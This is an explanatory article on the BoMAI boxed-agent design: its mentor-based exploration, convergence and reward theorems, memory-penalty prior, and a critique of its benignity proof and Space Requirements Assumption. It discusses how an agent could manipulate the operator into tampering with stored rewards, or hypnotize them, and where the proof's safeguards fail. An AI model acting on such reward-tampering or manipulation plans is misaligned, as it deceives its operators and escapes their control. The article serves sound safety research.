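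Cohen and colleagues suggest that many copies of BoMAI could share one mentor, and that people could dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, though this would give up any guarantee of further improvement.

### Why the predictions become accurate

Theorem 2 is about what would happen if the mentor ran the next episode. With probability 1, the MAP model's probability for every possible course of that episode converges to the true probability.

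The proof shows that a lasting error would keep bringing the mentor back. Let z be the lowest posterior weight that the true pair of world and mentor ever has. It is positive with probability 1, because the expected value of 1 divided by that weight never increases from one episode to the next. Now suppose that the MAP model and the true model disagree by at least ε about the probability of some course of events. At least one of them gives it a probability of ε or more, and both have a weight of at least z, so BoMAI itself gives it at least z · ε. If those events occurred, the ratio between the two models' weights would change by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε). BoMAI would therefore learn something, and Cohen and colleagues calculate that

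IG ≥ ½ · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))².

If errors of this size recurred forever, p would keep returning to some fixed positive level, and the sum of its squares would be infinite, which Theorem 1 rules out.

With z = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the minimum is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. If η = 1, BoMAI might call the mentor only once in eight billion episodes while its model was wrong by ten percentage points. BoMAI also cannot calculate z, because it does not know which model is true. The proof therefore does not let operators infer from a low exploration probability that the model is accurate.

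Theorem 3 is the same result for π*, BoMAI's own policy. The proof uses the outside observer, who predicts the whole interaction, a mixture of the mentor's episodes and BoMAI's. Once BoMAI runs more than half of the episodes, any error it makes about its own policy causes an error at least half as large in the observer's predictions. Since the observer's errors vanish, BoMAI's must vanish too.

This convergence can be very slow because BoMAI uses the MAP model. Hutter (2009) explains why in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, using models that make definite predictions. A MAP predictor uses the simplest model that fits the data until that model makes a mistake, then moves to the next. If the true model is the millionth on the list, the predictor can make 999,999 mistakes. A weighted majority vote makes only about 40 when the weights fall off as one over the square of a model's position,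 because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. For models that give probabilities, Hutter's bound on the total one-step error is 21 · 2ᴷ for MAP and K · ln 2 for the mixture, where K is the complexity of the truth in bits. With K = 1,000, these are about 2 × 10³⁰² and 693. Poland and Hutter also found an exponential gap between the bounds in an earlier paper, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*. BoMAI uses MAP despite the slower guarantee because its safety theorem is about whether the one model it plans with is benign.

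Giving the mentor a long run of episodes at the start does not solve this problem. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen replied to Christiano that a longer run also delays the point at which the model becomes accurate about BoMAI's own policy. A model that predicts accurately for the mentor's choices may still be wrong about the different choices BoMAI makes when it takes over.

### Matching the mentor's reward

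Theorem 4 combines these results to show that, with probability 1, any shortfall in BoMAI's expected reward per episode relative to the mentor's tends to zero.

Suppose the MAP model predicts a total reward of 7.2 for π* and 7.0 for the mentor's policy, and each prediction is off by at most 0.1. Then π* earns at least 7.1, and the mentor would earn at most 7.1. BoMAI chose π* because it has the highest predicted reward, so its prediction is never below the mentor's. As the errors go to zero, so does any amount by which π* could fall short of the mentor. The remaining mentor episodes do not affect the result, because their share also goes to zero.

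Cohen and colleagues call this human-level intelligence because it holds for any task that the operator can reward. They expect BoMAI to do vastly better than people, since it would learn everything that can be learned from its observations, but they call this speculation. Under the theorem, BoMAI might never do better than the mentor. For example, if the MAP model wrongly predicts a low reward for a brilliant answer that the mentor would never give, BoMAI may never try it.

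The theorem also compares BoMAI with a mentor who starts from the same history. If BoMAI does irreparable damage in episode 50, the mentor in episode 51 also starts with that damage. BoMAI can therefore satisfy the theorem even after causing a disaster that the mentor would have avoided.

### Why BoMAI does not explore by itself

BoMAI's exploration rule comes from Inq, an agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). Like BoMAI, Inq explores more when it expects to learn more, but it chooses the experiments itself. It is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in every environment of the class it considers, it eventually does as well as any agent could from its current position. Lattimore and Hutter defined this standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011).

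In the curiosity paper, Cohen and colleagues prove that this standard is dangerous. Take any event, such as the agent's own destruction. With probability 1, either the event happens or, after some point, the agent has no more recognizable opportunities to cause it with any fixed positive probability. They call an agent that can no longer destroy itself "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to reach that state.

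The proof starts with an agent that tries some plan, such as pressing a red button, only nine times, although it keeps getting the chance. Another computable world is identical to the real one except that the tenth press brings maximal reward forever. The agent never presses a tenth time, so it has the same experiences in both worlds. It is not asymptotically optimal in the second world, because it keeps passing up maximal reward there. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world must therefore try every such plan infinitely often. If each try has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 tries is at most about 0.005%.

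This proof needs a "No Heaven" assumption, that the agent cannot approach maximal reward forever in the real world. Otherwise it might already be doing so well that it had no reason to try the button again. The assumption could fail in BoMAI's room if an operator became devoted enough to give full reward from then on. But Cohen and colleagues report that the main known agents of this kind, including Inq, try everything whether or not the assumption holds. A weaker standard of optimal performance only on average over time leads to a similar theorem. In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a discussion of BoMAI, Cohen argued more bluntly that an agent with this kind of curiosity has to try killing everyone, in case it turns out to be a cheat code.

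A Bayesian agent like AIXI does not have to be this curious. In one of the curiosity paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second gives 0 at first but may switch to giving 1 forever at some unknown step, and the agent initially assigns a 50% chance that it never will. If the second action still gives 0 at step 100, the chance that it will ever switch falls to 1 in 103. For an agent that discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so it never tries again. This is sensible, but the agent would miss the higher reward if the switch came at step 101.

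The mentor is a compromise between these extremes. BoMAI gives up the guarantee of eventually finding the best strategy, and its deliberate exploration is only as dangerous as the mentor's own behaviour. Cohen and colleagues have the mentor choose the actions instead of vetoing the agent's because a person might not recognize some disastrous plans as dangerous. These plans are so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry them out.

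They tested the idea with Mentee, a far-sighted relative of BoMAI that plans with the full Bayes mixture. The test world was a 10 × 10 grid with rewards, walls, and traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than Inq, two other self-exploring agents and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The test favored Mentee because the mentor already knew about every irreversible danger.

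Even with a perfect mentor, only deliberate exploration is safe. Cohen and colleagues warn that Mentee might generalize badly and destroy itself while following its own plan. BoMAI has the same weakness. If its MAP model wrongly predicts a high reward for something nobody has tried, BoMAI will try it without consulting the mentor.

More recent work counts such mistakes against the agent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) shows that, with a mentor and an assumption about generalizing between similar situations, avoiding catastrophe is no harder than ordinary online learning. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to earning reward over time. It compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned on a separate run from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to "Heaven" and the agent to "Hell",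 the agent's shortfall over T steps is T − 1. In the comparison used for Theorem 4, the mentor would be in Hell too. The 2025 paper shows that the average shortfall per step and the share of steps that need the mentor both go to zero as T grows. However, this result only covers environments where the next state depends on just the current state and action, while BoMAI's world-models can depend on the whole history.

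## The memory penalty and the proof of eventual benignity

To make BoMAI learn that the room is sealed, Cohen and colleagues reduce a world-model's prior weight for every unit of memory it uses during an episode. They prove that if the penalty is harsh enough and one assumption about memory holds, the MAP model will probably become benign eventually and stay benign.

### A model in which tampering pays

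When the operator enters a reward, the computer stores it in memory, where someone could later change it. In their 2019 version, Cohen and colleagues give pseudocode for two world-models that treat this possibility differently. The entered-reward model simulates the world until the operator types an observation and a reward, then outputs them. The tampered-memory model simulates another year, then outputs what the simulated computer has stored for the original timestep.

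As long as nobody changes the memory, the two models make identical predictions, so experience never changes the ratio of their weights.

The two models make different predictions about plans that nobody has tried. Suppose an episode has ten timesteps and honest work earns 0.7 per step. BoMAI could put something in its text that leads the operator, after leaving the room, to start a process that sets all ten stored rewards to 1. Under the entered-reward model, this adds nothing to the honest total of 7. Under the tampered-memory model, if the process has an 80% chance of working, the expected total is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 = 9.4. Planning with the tampered-memory model therefore gives BoMAI a reason to shape the outside world, even though the room is perfectly sealed. Cohen wrote in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* that it took him months to notice this model.

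In the same discussion, Christiano doubted that the theorem needed special machinery to exclude the tampered-memory model. If BoMAI acts on the plan, the model predicts rewards of 1, the operator enters 0.7, and the model loses weight. This can happen only a finite number of times, so it eventually stops. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that doesn't rely on dangerous behaviour along the way. He wanted BoMAI's predictions about untested plans to become benign without anyone testing those plans. Christiano was not convinced that the design achieved this, because many things besides the computer's memory could cause the same problem.

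### The first remedy was a penalty on slow models

The 2019 versions penalized computation time. Each world-model had a limit of ℓ computation steps per episode, and the prior multiplied its weight by β^ℓ. The designers then had to make sure that tampered-memory models were slower than the true model, which they did with an amnesia drug.

Before leaving, the operator entered an antechamber and, with a fixed probability, had to take a drug that erased their memory of the episode. The tampered-memory model can output a reward only after simulating the following year, so it must first predict whether the operator will remember the episode. If the prediction is wrong, it has to simulate the year again. Cohen and colleagues assumed that every wrong prediction adds at least some fixed number of steps, compared with the fastest model of the entered reward, and called this the Useless Computation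 Assumption.

For example, suppose the chance of taking the drug is one half and every wrong guess adds at least 1,000 steps. However the model guesses, it then needs at least 500 extra steps per episode on average. With β = 0.9, this reduces its prior weight by a factor of nearly 10²³, and experience never offsets this reduction.

Christiano found a way around the penalty in the early 2019 version, which weighted a world-model by the length of the shortest program that could print its description and didn't count the time the program took to print it. If simulating the true physics takes 10¹⁵ steps and β is below 0.999, as he supposed, the penalty reduces the true model's weight by a factor of at least exp(10¹²).

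A slightly longer program could avoid nearly all of this. It would contain the same physics, compute the predictions for the first N episodes in advance for every possible sequence of actions and observations, and print a description of a machine that only looks them up in a table. The extra length is a few bits plus the bits needed to specify N. A short program can specify an enormous N, so the table would have the advantage until N is too large for any program of about 10¹² bits to specify. Christiano put this point at the "busy beaver" number for 10¹², the longest time a program of that length can run before stopping. Busy beaver numbers grow faster than any computable function, so the speed penalty would have no effect for longer than anyone could wait.

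Cohen agreed, and said he had not noticed how bad the problem was before the limit. He gave Christiano a prize for the comment, and in May 2019 he replaced the prior with one based on the number of states in the machine. A large table needs many states, so the new prior penalized it heavily.

The May version still relied on assumptions that are hard to evaluate. One, the No Grue Assumption, was that a model that runs one procedure in some situations and a different one in others has a lower prior weight than a model that runs one of them everywhere. It is named after a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some future date and blue afterwards. Another assumption was that any short English sentence describing the behaviour of a sufficiently accurate model must describe it as simulating some feature of the real world. Both assumptions depended on what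 counts as a short English sentence.

When the paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in February 2020, Cohen announced that the prior was "totally different, and much better", because it now penalized memory instead of time. BoMAI no longer needed the amnesia drug, and a single assumption about memory replaced the assumptions about useless computation and grue.

### A machine with two kinds of memory

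The new prior is based on a special kind of Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. A fixed table determines its next step from the symbols under its heads and which of its S internal states it is in.

Cohen and colleagues give their machine five tapes. It reads BoMAI's actions from one and random bits, which it uses to simulate chance events, from another. It writes observations and rewards on a third. The other two are work tapes, one with ℓ cells and the other with no limit.

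The machine alternates between two phases:

- **During an episode**, it reads actions and writes observations and rewards. It can use the bounded work tape, but it can't move along the unbounded one.
- **Between episodes**, it can use both work tapes, but it can't write any observations or rewards. As soon as it reads the next action, a new episode begins.

The random bits turn the machine into a world-model. The model assigns an observation and reward the probability that the machine writes them, given the actions so far.

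These rules favor models that treat the outside world as frozen during an episode. Suppose an election takes place while the operator is in the room. A correct model doesn't have to compute the result until the door opens, because nobody in the room can learn of it before then. During the episode, the model uses the bounded tape to simulate only the room, the operator and what the operator knows. When the episode ends, it adds the operator's new knowledge to its much larger simulation of the outside world, computes what has happened there, and copies the relevant parts to the bounded tape for the next episode.

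The tampered-memory model can't wait in this way. It has to output the reward for timestep 3 before it can read the action for timestep 4, and this reward depends on what the operator does over the following year. It therefore seems that the model must simulate the outside world on the bounded tape, in addition to the room.

A lookup table is much less useful here than in the early 2019 version. The machine could compute one between episodes, but it couldn't search the unbounded tape during an episode, so the table would have to fit on the bounded tape or in the machine's states. BoMAI's actions are text, and a table with an answer to every possible 100-character message made of 26 letters and a space would need about 10¹⁴³ entries.

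### The prior

The prior weight of a world-model ν is

w(ν) ∝ β^Space(ν) / (S² · N_S), where Space(ν) = ℓ + log₂ S.

- S is the number of internal states of the machine that computes ν.
- N_S is the number of different machines with S states, which grows exponentially with S.
- ℓ is the number of cells on the bounded work tape.
- β is the space penalty, a number between 0 and 1. Smaller values are harsher.
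- The symbol ∝ means that a constant, the same for every model, makes all the weights add up to 1.

The penalty includes the term log₂ S because a machine can also store information in its internal state, and doubling the number of states adds as much memory as one more cell of tape. A notation table in the 2021 paper still lists an older penalty, β^ℓ, which a model could avoid by using more states and less tape.

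Dividing by N_S splits the weight among all the machines with S states, and dividing by S² keeps the total over all values of S finite. A machine that uses 20 more cells than another with the same number of states has a prior weight about a million times smaller when β = 0.5, and 10⁴⁰ times smaller when β = 0.01. The prior does not penalize running time or memory used between episodes.

Each model's memory limit ℓ is the same in every episode, so BoMAI no longer considers every computable world-model. It leaves out any world in which the memory needed to simulate an episode grows without limit from episode to episode. The assumption of prior support, that BoMAI gives some weight to the truth, now requires that some fixed amount of memory is always enough to simulate one episode in the room. This seems reasonable for a small room and a limited time.

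### What "benign" means

A benign world-model is, roughly, one in which rewards don't depend on events outside the room caused by the current episode's actions. Taken literally, this makes no sense, because a world-model is a machine that outputs numbers, and no real event outside the room causes those numbers. Cohen and colleagues therefore first connect a model's rewards to something in the real world, and then ask what causes that.

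"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" defines a real-world feature as a function F that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to states of the real world. F may be undefined for some states, but it must take a value at least once between any two of BoMAI's actions. F(i, j) is the first value after the action at timestep j of episode i. Two examples of real-world features are the last reward that the operator entered and the reward that the computer's memory will contain a year from now.

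A world-model ν *models* F if, for every sequence of actions and every timestep, the reward ν outputs has the same probability distribution as F(i, j) would have in the real world after those actions. Maximizing reward in ν is then the same as maximizing F in the real world.

A world-model is *benign* if it models some feature F such that actions in episode i cannot affect F(i, j) through the outside world. The entered-reward model is benign. The tampered-memory model is not, because BoMAI's text can influence what the operator does outside, and the operator's actions there can change the memory. Influence inside the room doesn't count, so a model that correctly predicts how to hypnotize the operator into giving full reward is still benign.

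The definition of "models" is strict because it covers actions that nobody will ever take and requires the probabilities to match exactly. A model can therefore fail to be benign either because it models a feature that depends on the outside world, as the tampered-memory model does, or because its rewards do not match any recognizable feature.

The last definition, of accuracy, uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sets of predictions give to any event. A world-model is *ε-accurate on-policy after i* if its predictions are within a distance of ε of the true environment's, given the history up to episode i and the policy that BoMAI follows. The events include everything that could happen in all future episodes, so a model whose predictions about any later episode are off by more than ε doesn't meet the definition.

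### The Space Requirements Assumption

The proof needs the following assumption, in addition to prior support:

For every sufficiently small ε, with probability 1, any non-benign world-model that is ε-accurate on-policy after some episode i uses more space than μ.

The idea is that any accurate model has to simulate the room, and a non-benign one also has to simulate some of the outside world. The proof can be valid even if this idea is false.

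The assumption also implies that the room is sealed. The true environment μ is perfectly accurate, so if μ were non-benign, the assumption would require it to use more space than itself. If the operator could signal to the outside during an episode and affect later rewards in the same episode, μ would be non-benign, the assumption would be false, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

### Lemma 4: large models eventually lose the lead

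Lemma 4 says that by making β small enough, the designers can make it as likely as they want that, from some episode onward, BoMAI's MAP model never uses more space than μ. In symbols, with ν̂(i) for the MAP model in episode i,

lim (β → 0) inf over π of P[ there is an i₀ such that Space(ν̂(i)) ≤ Space(μ) for all i > i₀ ] = 1.

The events come from the true environment μ with actions chosen by π. The result takes the lowest value over all policies π, so it holds however BoMAI behaves.

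The proof has four steps.

1. **Combine the large models.** Take every world-model that uses more space than μ, and replace them all with a single model ρ, their average weighted by prior weight. The prior weight of ρ is the sum of theirs.

2. **Compare leaders.** If a large model has the highest posterior weight in the original set, ρ has the highest weight in the new one, because the weight of ρ is at least as high as that of any model it contains. It is therefore enough to show that ρ is unlikely to lead.

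3. **Limit the luck of ρ.** Consider the ratio ρ(h)/μ(h), which compares how much probability the two models gave to the history h. It starts at 1, and if μ is true, its expected value never increases. Hutter's 2009 paper on MAP prediction shows that the probability of this ratio reaching c infinitely often is at most 1/c.

4. **Make β small.** For ρ to lead, it must have at least as much posterior weight as μ, so the ratio has to reach w(μ)/w(ρ). Every model in ρ uses more space than μ, so as β shrinks, w(ρ) falls faster than w(μ), and w(μ)/w(ρ) eventually exceeds any number c. The probability that a large model leads infinitely often is then less than 1/c.

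In the second step, Cohen and colleagues also claim that if a small model leads in the original set, it leads in the new one, which isn't always true. If a small model has a weight of 0.3 and seven large models have 0.1 each, the small model leads, but combining the large ones into ρ gives ρ a weight of 0.7, so ρ leads. The mistake is harmless because the rest of the proof doesn't use this claim.

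The third step works like a fair bet. Suppose μ assigns heads a probability of 0.5 and ρ assigns it 0.8. Heads multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and tails multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the coin is fair, these two factors average exactly 1. A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets, without borrowing, has at most a 1% chance of ever having $100.

This standard result, known as Ville's inequality, bounds the probability that the ratio *ever* reaches c, whereas the lemma uses only a bound on the probability that it does so infinitely often. So with probability at least 1 − 1/c, a model that uses more space than μ never leads, even in the first episode.

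### Theorem 5: eventual benignity

Theorem 5 is the safety result:

lim (β → 0) P[ there is an i₀ such that ν̂(i) is benign for all i > i₀ ] = 1,

where BoMAI now follows its own policy, including the episodes led by the mentor. Like all results in computer science, as Cohen and colleagues put it, the theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The proof starts by choosing an ε small enough for the Space Requirements Assumption. It then considers three facts:

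| Fact | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| From some episode onward, the MAP model is ε-accurate on-policy | Hutter's convergence theorem | 1 |
| Every non-benign model that is ε-accurate uses more space than μ | Space Requirements Assumption | 1 |
| From some episode onward, the MAP model uses no more space than μ | Lemma 4 | Approaches 1 as β approaches 0 |

Suppose all three are true, and take any episode late enough for the first and third to have taken effect. If the MAP model in that episode were non-benign, it would also be ε-accurate, so it would use more space than μ. But it doesn't use more space than μ, so it must be benign. The probability that all three are true equals the probability of the third, which approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

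By Ville's inequality, a small enough β makes large models unlikely ever to be the MAP model, so the theorem's waiting time is the time the MAP model takes to become accurate. Until then, the MAP model may be a small model that is both inaccurate and non-benign, since neither the lemma nor the assumption rules this out.

The order of the two limits matters because the designers choose β before the first episode and never change it. For that β, there is some probability that BoMAI's model is benign in every episode from some episode i₀ onward, and a small enough β makes this probability as close to 1 as desired. The value of i₀ depends on both β and the history, and the theorem puts no upper bound on it.

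Reversing the order would change the result. If the designers fixed the number of episodes at 1,000 and then kept shrinking β, the penalty would eventually outweigh all the evidence from those episodes. The MAP model would then be one of the smallest machines that gave the observed events nonzero probability, however badly it predicted them.

The May 2019 theorem had the stronger conclusion that, for any β below some threshold, BoMAI would eventually have a benign model with probability 1. Its proof compared the truth with tampered-memory models that had made exactly the same predictions, so neither could gain weight relative to the other by luck. The later theorem also covers non-benign models whose predictions differ slightly from the truth. These models can gain weight by luck, and the proof shows only that this is unlikely.

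### How small β has to be

Cohen and colleagues don't say what value of β gives a particular level of confidence. It can be worked out from their proof, but the calculation here and the figures below are not theirs. The calculation treats Space as a whole number, so any model larger than μ is larger by at least one unit.

Let s be the space μ uses and S the number of states in its machine. The weight of μ is proportional to β^s/(S² · N_S).

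Now add up the weights of all the larger models. Consider a machine with T states. Its versions with s + 1 units, s + 2 units and so on have a total weight of at most

(β^(s+1) + β^(s+2) + …) / (T² · N_T) = β^(s+1) / ((1 − β) · T² · N_T).

There are N_T such machines, so their combined weight is at most β^(s+1)/((1 − β) · T²). Summing this bound over all T gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.64 times β^(s+1)/(1 − β).

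Dividing by the weight of μ gives

w(ρ)/w(μ) ≤ 1.64 · S² · N_S · β/(1 − β).

By Ville's inequality, this is also a limit on the probability that a larger model ever leads. To keep the probability below δ, the designers need

β ≈ 0.6 · δ/(S² · N_S).

The space used by μ cancels out, so the required penalty depends on how complicated the true environment's machine is, not on how much memory it uses. In a toy case with S² · N_S = 4,000, a 99% guarantee requires β to be about 0.0000015. For the real world, S² · N_S might be around 2^100,000, which corresponds to a machine that takes about 12 kilobytes to describe. A 99% guarantee would then require β to be about 2^−100,007.

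Treating Space as a whole number makes the result look better than it is, because the term log₂ S in the actual definition is usually not a whole number. If μ's machine has 1,000 states, a machine with 1,001 states and the same tape is larger by only 0.0014 units. Penalizing that difference as much as the calculation above penalizes a whole unit means raising the required β to about the 700th power. Rounding Space up to the next whole number in the definition of the prior would solve this problem.

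A more basic difficulty is that the designers don't know S, since they don't know the true environment. They could choose a β small enough for any plausible S, but this makes BoMAI slower to learn.

### How much evidence the true model needs

A harsh penalty reduces the weight of the true model as well as that of larger models. To outweigh a smaller model, the true model has to predict better for long enough to make up for the difference in prior weight. It needs log₂(1/β) bits of evidence for each unit of space it uses beyond what the smaller model uses, where one bit doubles its weight relative to the smaller model's.

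Suppose the true model needs 10¹⁵ units of space during an episode, or about 125 terabytes, and a rival needs very few. An exact simulation would probably need far more, since a human body alone contains nearly 10²⁸ atoms. Suppose also that there is one episode per hour and that the true model predicts better than the rival by 1,000 bits per episode, which is generous if the operator types only a page or two.

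| β | Cost per unit of space | Evidence needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.0014 bits | 1.4 × 10¹² bits | 165,000 years |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 10¹⁵ bits | 114 million years |
| 0.001 | 10 bits | 10¹⁶ bits | 1.1 billion years |
| 2^−100,007 | 100,007 bits | 10²⁰ bits | 11 trillion years |

Only the last value of β is small enough for the 99% guarantee in the example above. For the other three, the formula gives a limit far above 1, so it provides no assurance.

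In the meantime, BoMAI would use models of intermediate size, moving to larger ones that predict better as evidence accumulates. It might become useful long before it reaches the true model. Cohen expected this when discussing the speed penalty in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. A commenter asked whether the MAP model would simply copy random bits to its output if β were far too small. Cohen agreed that it would for a long time, but said this isn't dangerous. He advised approaching the right value of β "from below", starting with a very harsh penalty and relaxing it.

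This could help designers find a setting at which BoMAI is useful. But they couldn't tell from its performance whether they had relaxed the penalty too far, because a tampered-memory model predicts as well as the true model until someone acts on it.

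## Whether benign models need less memory than the alternatives

BoMAI's safety theorem assumes that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory during an episode than the true environment μ (the Space Requirements Assumption). Intuitively, simulating some of the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues don't prove the assumption, but they invite others to evaluate it formally and suggest that it might follow from other reasonable assumptions.

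The assumption requires every accurate non-benign model to use more memory than the most compact machine that computes μ. The margin can be tiny, but a single exception makes the assumption false.

### Evidence from OpenAI Gym

Cohen and colleagues tested the looser claim that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, and its public leaderboard as of 3 September 2019.

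For each environment, the comparison used the agent with the least memory among those that performed above the median and used a neural network. Memory was measured by the width of the network's widest hidden layer (the layers between input and output), and the environment's size by its state dimension, the number of values that describe its state. Environments where the agent sees raw pixels were excluded because state dimension doesn't work as a measure of size there. Several others had no agent that met both conditions, which left ten environments.

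| Environment | State dimension | Width of widest hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| CartPole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of about 0.9. The entries of 11 for Walker2d and Ant look like mistakes, since agents in Gym received 17 numbers in Walker2d and 111 in Ant. Correcting them lowers the correlation only to about 0.85, even though the largest environment then has a network less than a tenth as wide as BipedalWalkerHardcore's.

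This is weak evidence for the assumption, and Cohen and colleagues (2020) don't claim to settle the matter. They call the result a proof of concept, which shows that experiments can bear on the assumption. Their next step would be to compare an environment with a second one that contains all of the first and more. The assumption needs only this comparison, but they had found no data for it.

The two BipedalWalker tasks come closest. The hardcore version adds obstacles to the same robot's path, and its network is four times as wide. But an agent must deal with the obstacles to do well there, whereas a correct model of BoMAI's room can omit the outside world until the episode ends. The two LunarLander tasks share the same simulated world and differ only in how the agent controls the engines, yet their networks also differ in width by a factor of two. So widths can differ this much even when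 the amount of world to model is the same.

These networks also differ from a world-model in that they choose actions rather than make predictions. An agent can land a spacecraft well without being able to predict everything that will happen to it. The assumption is about the least memory that allows nearly perfect prediction, but the networks' designers had no particular reason to make them as narrow as possible, and three of the ten have a width of exactly 64, a common default. None of the ten agents resembles a tampered-memory model or a manipulative one.

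### A harmless model that doesn't count as benign

The definition of "benign" causes a separate problem because it requires a model's rewards to match some real-world feature exactly at every timestep. Cohen and colleagues write that a non-benign model "may not model anything recognizable at all", which suggests that only recognizable features count, such as the reward the operator enters. On this narrow reading, a small error can make a harmless model non-benign. The examples that follow are not from their papers.

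The strict definition of accuracy already excludes many rounding errors, which are the obvious candidate. Suppose the operator gives full marks in 50.3% of episodes and a model predicts 50%. The total variation distance between the actual and predicted distributions is about 0.08 over 1,000 episodes, 0.66 over 100,000 and 0.997 over a million. Accuracy covers all future episodes together, so this model is not ε-accurate for any small ε, and the assumption doesn't apply to it.

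An error confined to past episodes, by contrast, gives BoMAI no reason to influence the outside world. Suppose a noisy fan distracts the operator during the first 100 episodes, and then somebody removes it for good. μ has to simulate the fan to get those episodes exactly right, which takes, say, 1,000 cells of the bounded tape. A model that leaves out the fan doesn't need those cells, and it is slightly wrong about the first 100 episodes but exactly right about all later ones.

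But the model's reward probabilities don't match the entered reward in the early episodes, so it is non-benign on the narrow reading. It also uses less memory than μ, because the tape length is the same in every episode and μ needs the extra 1,000 cells throughout. So the assumption is false in this case.

BoMAI would probably eventually plan with this model. With a space penalty of β = 0.5, using 1,000 fewer cells offsets 1,000 bits of evidence. If the model lost 50 bits in the early episodes by leaving out the fan, it would still be 950 bits ahead of μ, and later episodes would never reduce this lead because the two models now make the same predictions. A stronger penalty would increase the lead. The theorem's conclusion would then also be false, even though BoMAI would be safe.

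If the definition were relaxed to let a model's reward probabilities differ slightly from the feature's, BoMAI could act on even very small differences, because it maximizes expected reward exactly. In an episode of ten timesteps, a tolerance of 0.01 per timestep means that a model's estimate of a plan's total reward could be up to 0.1 too high. If the extra 0.1 depended on an event outside the room, BoMAI would have a reason to bring that event about whenever the competing plans were nearly as good.

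### If any function of the world's state counts

The formal definition allows practically any function of the world's state to count as a feature, recognizable or not. On this broad reading, the model without the fan is benign because some complicated function of the room's state has exactly the right probabilities, but unfortunately the tampered-memory model is benign too.

The computer in the room keeps a record of every action so far. Let G be a function that maps this record and the positions of some air molecules in the room to a reward. We can choose G so that, for each record, the random positions of the molecules produce each reward with exactly the probability that the tampered-memory model assigns to it. Such a function exists, even if nobody could ever compute it.

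G depends only on the state of the room, so nothing that the current episode's actions cause outside can affect it. The tampered-memory model therefore satisfies the definition of "benign", but it gives BoMAI the same incentives as before. In the earlier example, it still predicts a reward of 9.4 for a plan that leads the operator to tamper with the memory, and 7 for honest work. The same construction works for practically any world-model, so on the broad reading we can infer almost nothing about what BoMAI will do from a proof that its model is benign.

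A commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raised a similar objection in 2019. They asked whether real-world features are "dense", meaning that others are always arbitrarily close to the intended one, and whether this breaks the early 2019 version's assumption about short English descriptions. Cohen agreed that such features exist but said they don't break the assumption, because there are only finitely many short English sentences. The 2020 version dropped the assumption and didn't replace it with another limit on features.

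Restoring that limit wouldn't be enough, because a useful rule would have to allow the model without the fan and exclude G. Both have short descriptions. The model without the fan gives "the reward the operator would have entered if there had been no fan", and G gives "the reward the memory will probably contain in a year, judging by the actions so far".

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a mathematically precise account of real-world features would be an enormous project, but they argue that it only needs to be possible in principle. This is a fair reply to a complaint about missing details, but it doesn't settle which functions count as real-world features. The assumption has harmless exceptions if the term is read narrowly, and its conclusion is nearly empty if the term is read broadly.

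### Outside events at no extra memory cost

Even with a better definition, the intuition about memory could be wrong. A model might get its information about the outside world from something it has to simulate anyway, such as the operator's mind, which contains a lot of that information.

Two objections in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* raise this possibility for the early 2019 version, in which a model that simulated the wrong future was supposed to waste computation time. Joe Collman suggested that the computation might not be wasted, because simulating what the operator does after leaving could help to predict what the operator does in the room. Cohen replied that there only had to be some quicker way to get the same predictions. He wanted to derive this from a more basic principle, that the quickest way to simulate one possible future never includes simulating an incompatible one, but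 he couldn't formalize it. Collman accepted that the computation was unlikely to be perfectly useful, but he thought the principle was false because, for example, every detail of one possible future in a fractal world might reappear inside another.

David Krueger won one of Cohen's prizes for the related point that an accurate model of the operator already contains a forecast of events after the episode, because people think about the future when they decide what to do. Cohen agreed that an approximate model could reuse this forecast. But he didn't expect the operator to imagine everything outside the room that matters for later episodes, so simulating the wrong future would still waste some time.

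This point seems to apply more strongly to memory. An accurate model has to store the operator's plans on the bounded tape, since they affect what the operator types. Another model could set the reward to 1 whenever the operator intends to alter the computer's memory after leaving, and otherwise use the entered reward. If no operator has ever had this intention, the model has made the same predictions as μ. It needs almost no extra memory, because the operator's plans are already stored.

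This model is benign, even if only fairly natural features count, because the operator's intention is also a fact about the room. BoMAI would nevertheless try to persuade the operator to tamper, and the operator might do so. This is less dangerous than planning with the full tampered-memory model, because BoMAI would only need the operator to intend to tamper and would gain nothing from making the plan work.

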